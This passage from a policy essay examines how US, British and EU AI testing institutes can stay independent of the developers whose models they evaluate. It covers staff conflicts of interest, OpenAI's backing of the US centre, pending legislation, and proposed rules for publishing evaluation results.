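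Voluntary access gives developers some power over the government. The June order rules out any compulsory scheme and gives companies significant influence over which models it covers, according to CyberScoop. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the order was meant for models with a large jump in hacking ability, not every new version. A company that resented the government's last report could keep its next model out of the scheme by arguing that the jump was too small.

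Public institutes also recruit from developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that he wanted skilled people to join government for "tours of duty" and that they could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Someone on a two-year tour might hesitate to criticise a likely future employer.

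A commissioner can probably protect its independence by requiring new staff to sell their shares in developers, stay away from their old employer's models for a fixed period, and disclose any talks about a new job. Refusing to hire anyone from a developer would be a poor solution, because it would exclude many of the best testers. Past employment can also count against someone unfairly. Some officials believed, for example, that Burns lost his job because of the administration's feud with Anthropic.

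### OpenAI's support for its own tester

In a policy blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI called for CAISSI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with leading companies. OpenAI and other companies had also spoken to officials about preserving the centre's power.

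OpenAI may simply want competent testing. A skilled evaluator finds problems that a company has missed and makes fewer false accusations, and customers have more reason to believe its results. A better-funded institute would also depend less on free help from the companies it tests.

But OpenAI may also have preferred this tester to the likely alternative of more control by national-security officials. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about such officials finding their models risky and slowing their release. CAISI can't delay a release by itself, and Transformer notes that nobody at the leading companies is legally obliged to listen to it. A developer therefore gives up almost nothing by supporting it.

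A request for more money fits both explanations. A company's position on measures that could hurt it, such as compulsory access or publication without its consent, would be more informative. The argument for funding doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Kratsios and members of both parties in Congress, who don't sell AI models, have also supported more resources for the centre.

### Safeguards and where they exist

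| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access | The EU; AISI and CAISSI rely on voluntary access | That the public will see the results |
| Fixed publication dates | Apparently none of the three for model evaluations | That officials will obey the rule |
| Outside board | The EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office | That the office will follow its advice |
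| Parliamentary scrutiny | Britain, the EU and the US | That ministers will answer fully |
| Several funders | The AI Office, through the EU budget; AISI's Alignment Project, for research grants | That the funders will agree on what to publish |

The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. This removes one of the main reasons for secrecy, the need to keep developers happy. These powers also raise the stakes of each evaluation, so a company may challenge the method in court.

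In June, the US House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISSI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, FedScoop reports. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says it would essentially let the centre continue its present work. Developers could still refuse the centre access. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI safety legislation and warned against relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. The House was about to begin a recess lasting through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls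 on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee that the public can read the results. The Pentagon's weapons testing office has to post its annual reports to Congress online, but it now lets only people with a defence identity card read them, Military Times reports. The defence secretary had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. A publication rule therefore needs someone outside the institute who can enforce it, and the institute needs enough money to produce the reports.

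A workable rule might require the institute to publish a summary within 60 days of a model's release. A named official could delay publication for 90 days by giving a written reason, after which the institute would publish automatically unless the official renewed the delay. An outside board could read the withheld report and say publicly whether the reason was convincing. Board members would need fixed terms so that a minister couldn't replace anyone who objected.

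Parliamentary questions take little effort, but they have had limited success in Washington. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The testing framework was still secret on 10 September, eight days after the deadline. The senators may have received a private answer, but that would not help suppliers, customers or the public.

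Sharing the cost between several governments or foundations makes it harder for one of them to control an institute. If five funders each pay 20%, the institute could probably survive the loss of one. But the funders shouldn't all have a veto over publication. If each would approve 90% of reports, and they decided independently, all five would approve only

0.9⁵ = 59%.

When several organisations commission an evaluation together, it would be better to let any one of them publish the results. Two national institutes could use the same rule for joint tests like the one AISI and its American counterpart once carried out. Each would keep the full results and have the right to release an agreed summary, so neither government could suppress the findings alone. The developer would have to accept this before handing over the model.
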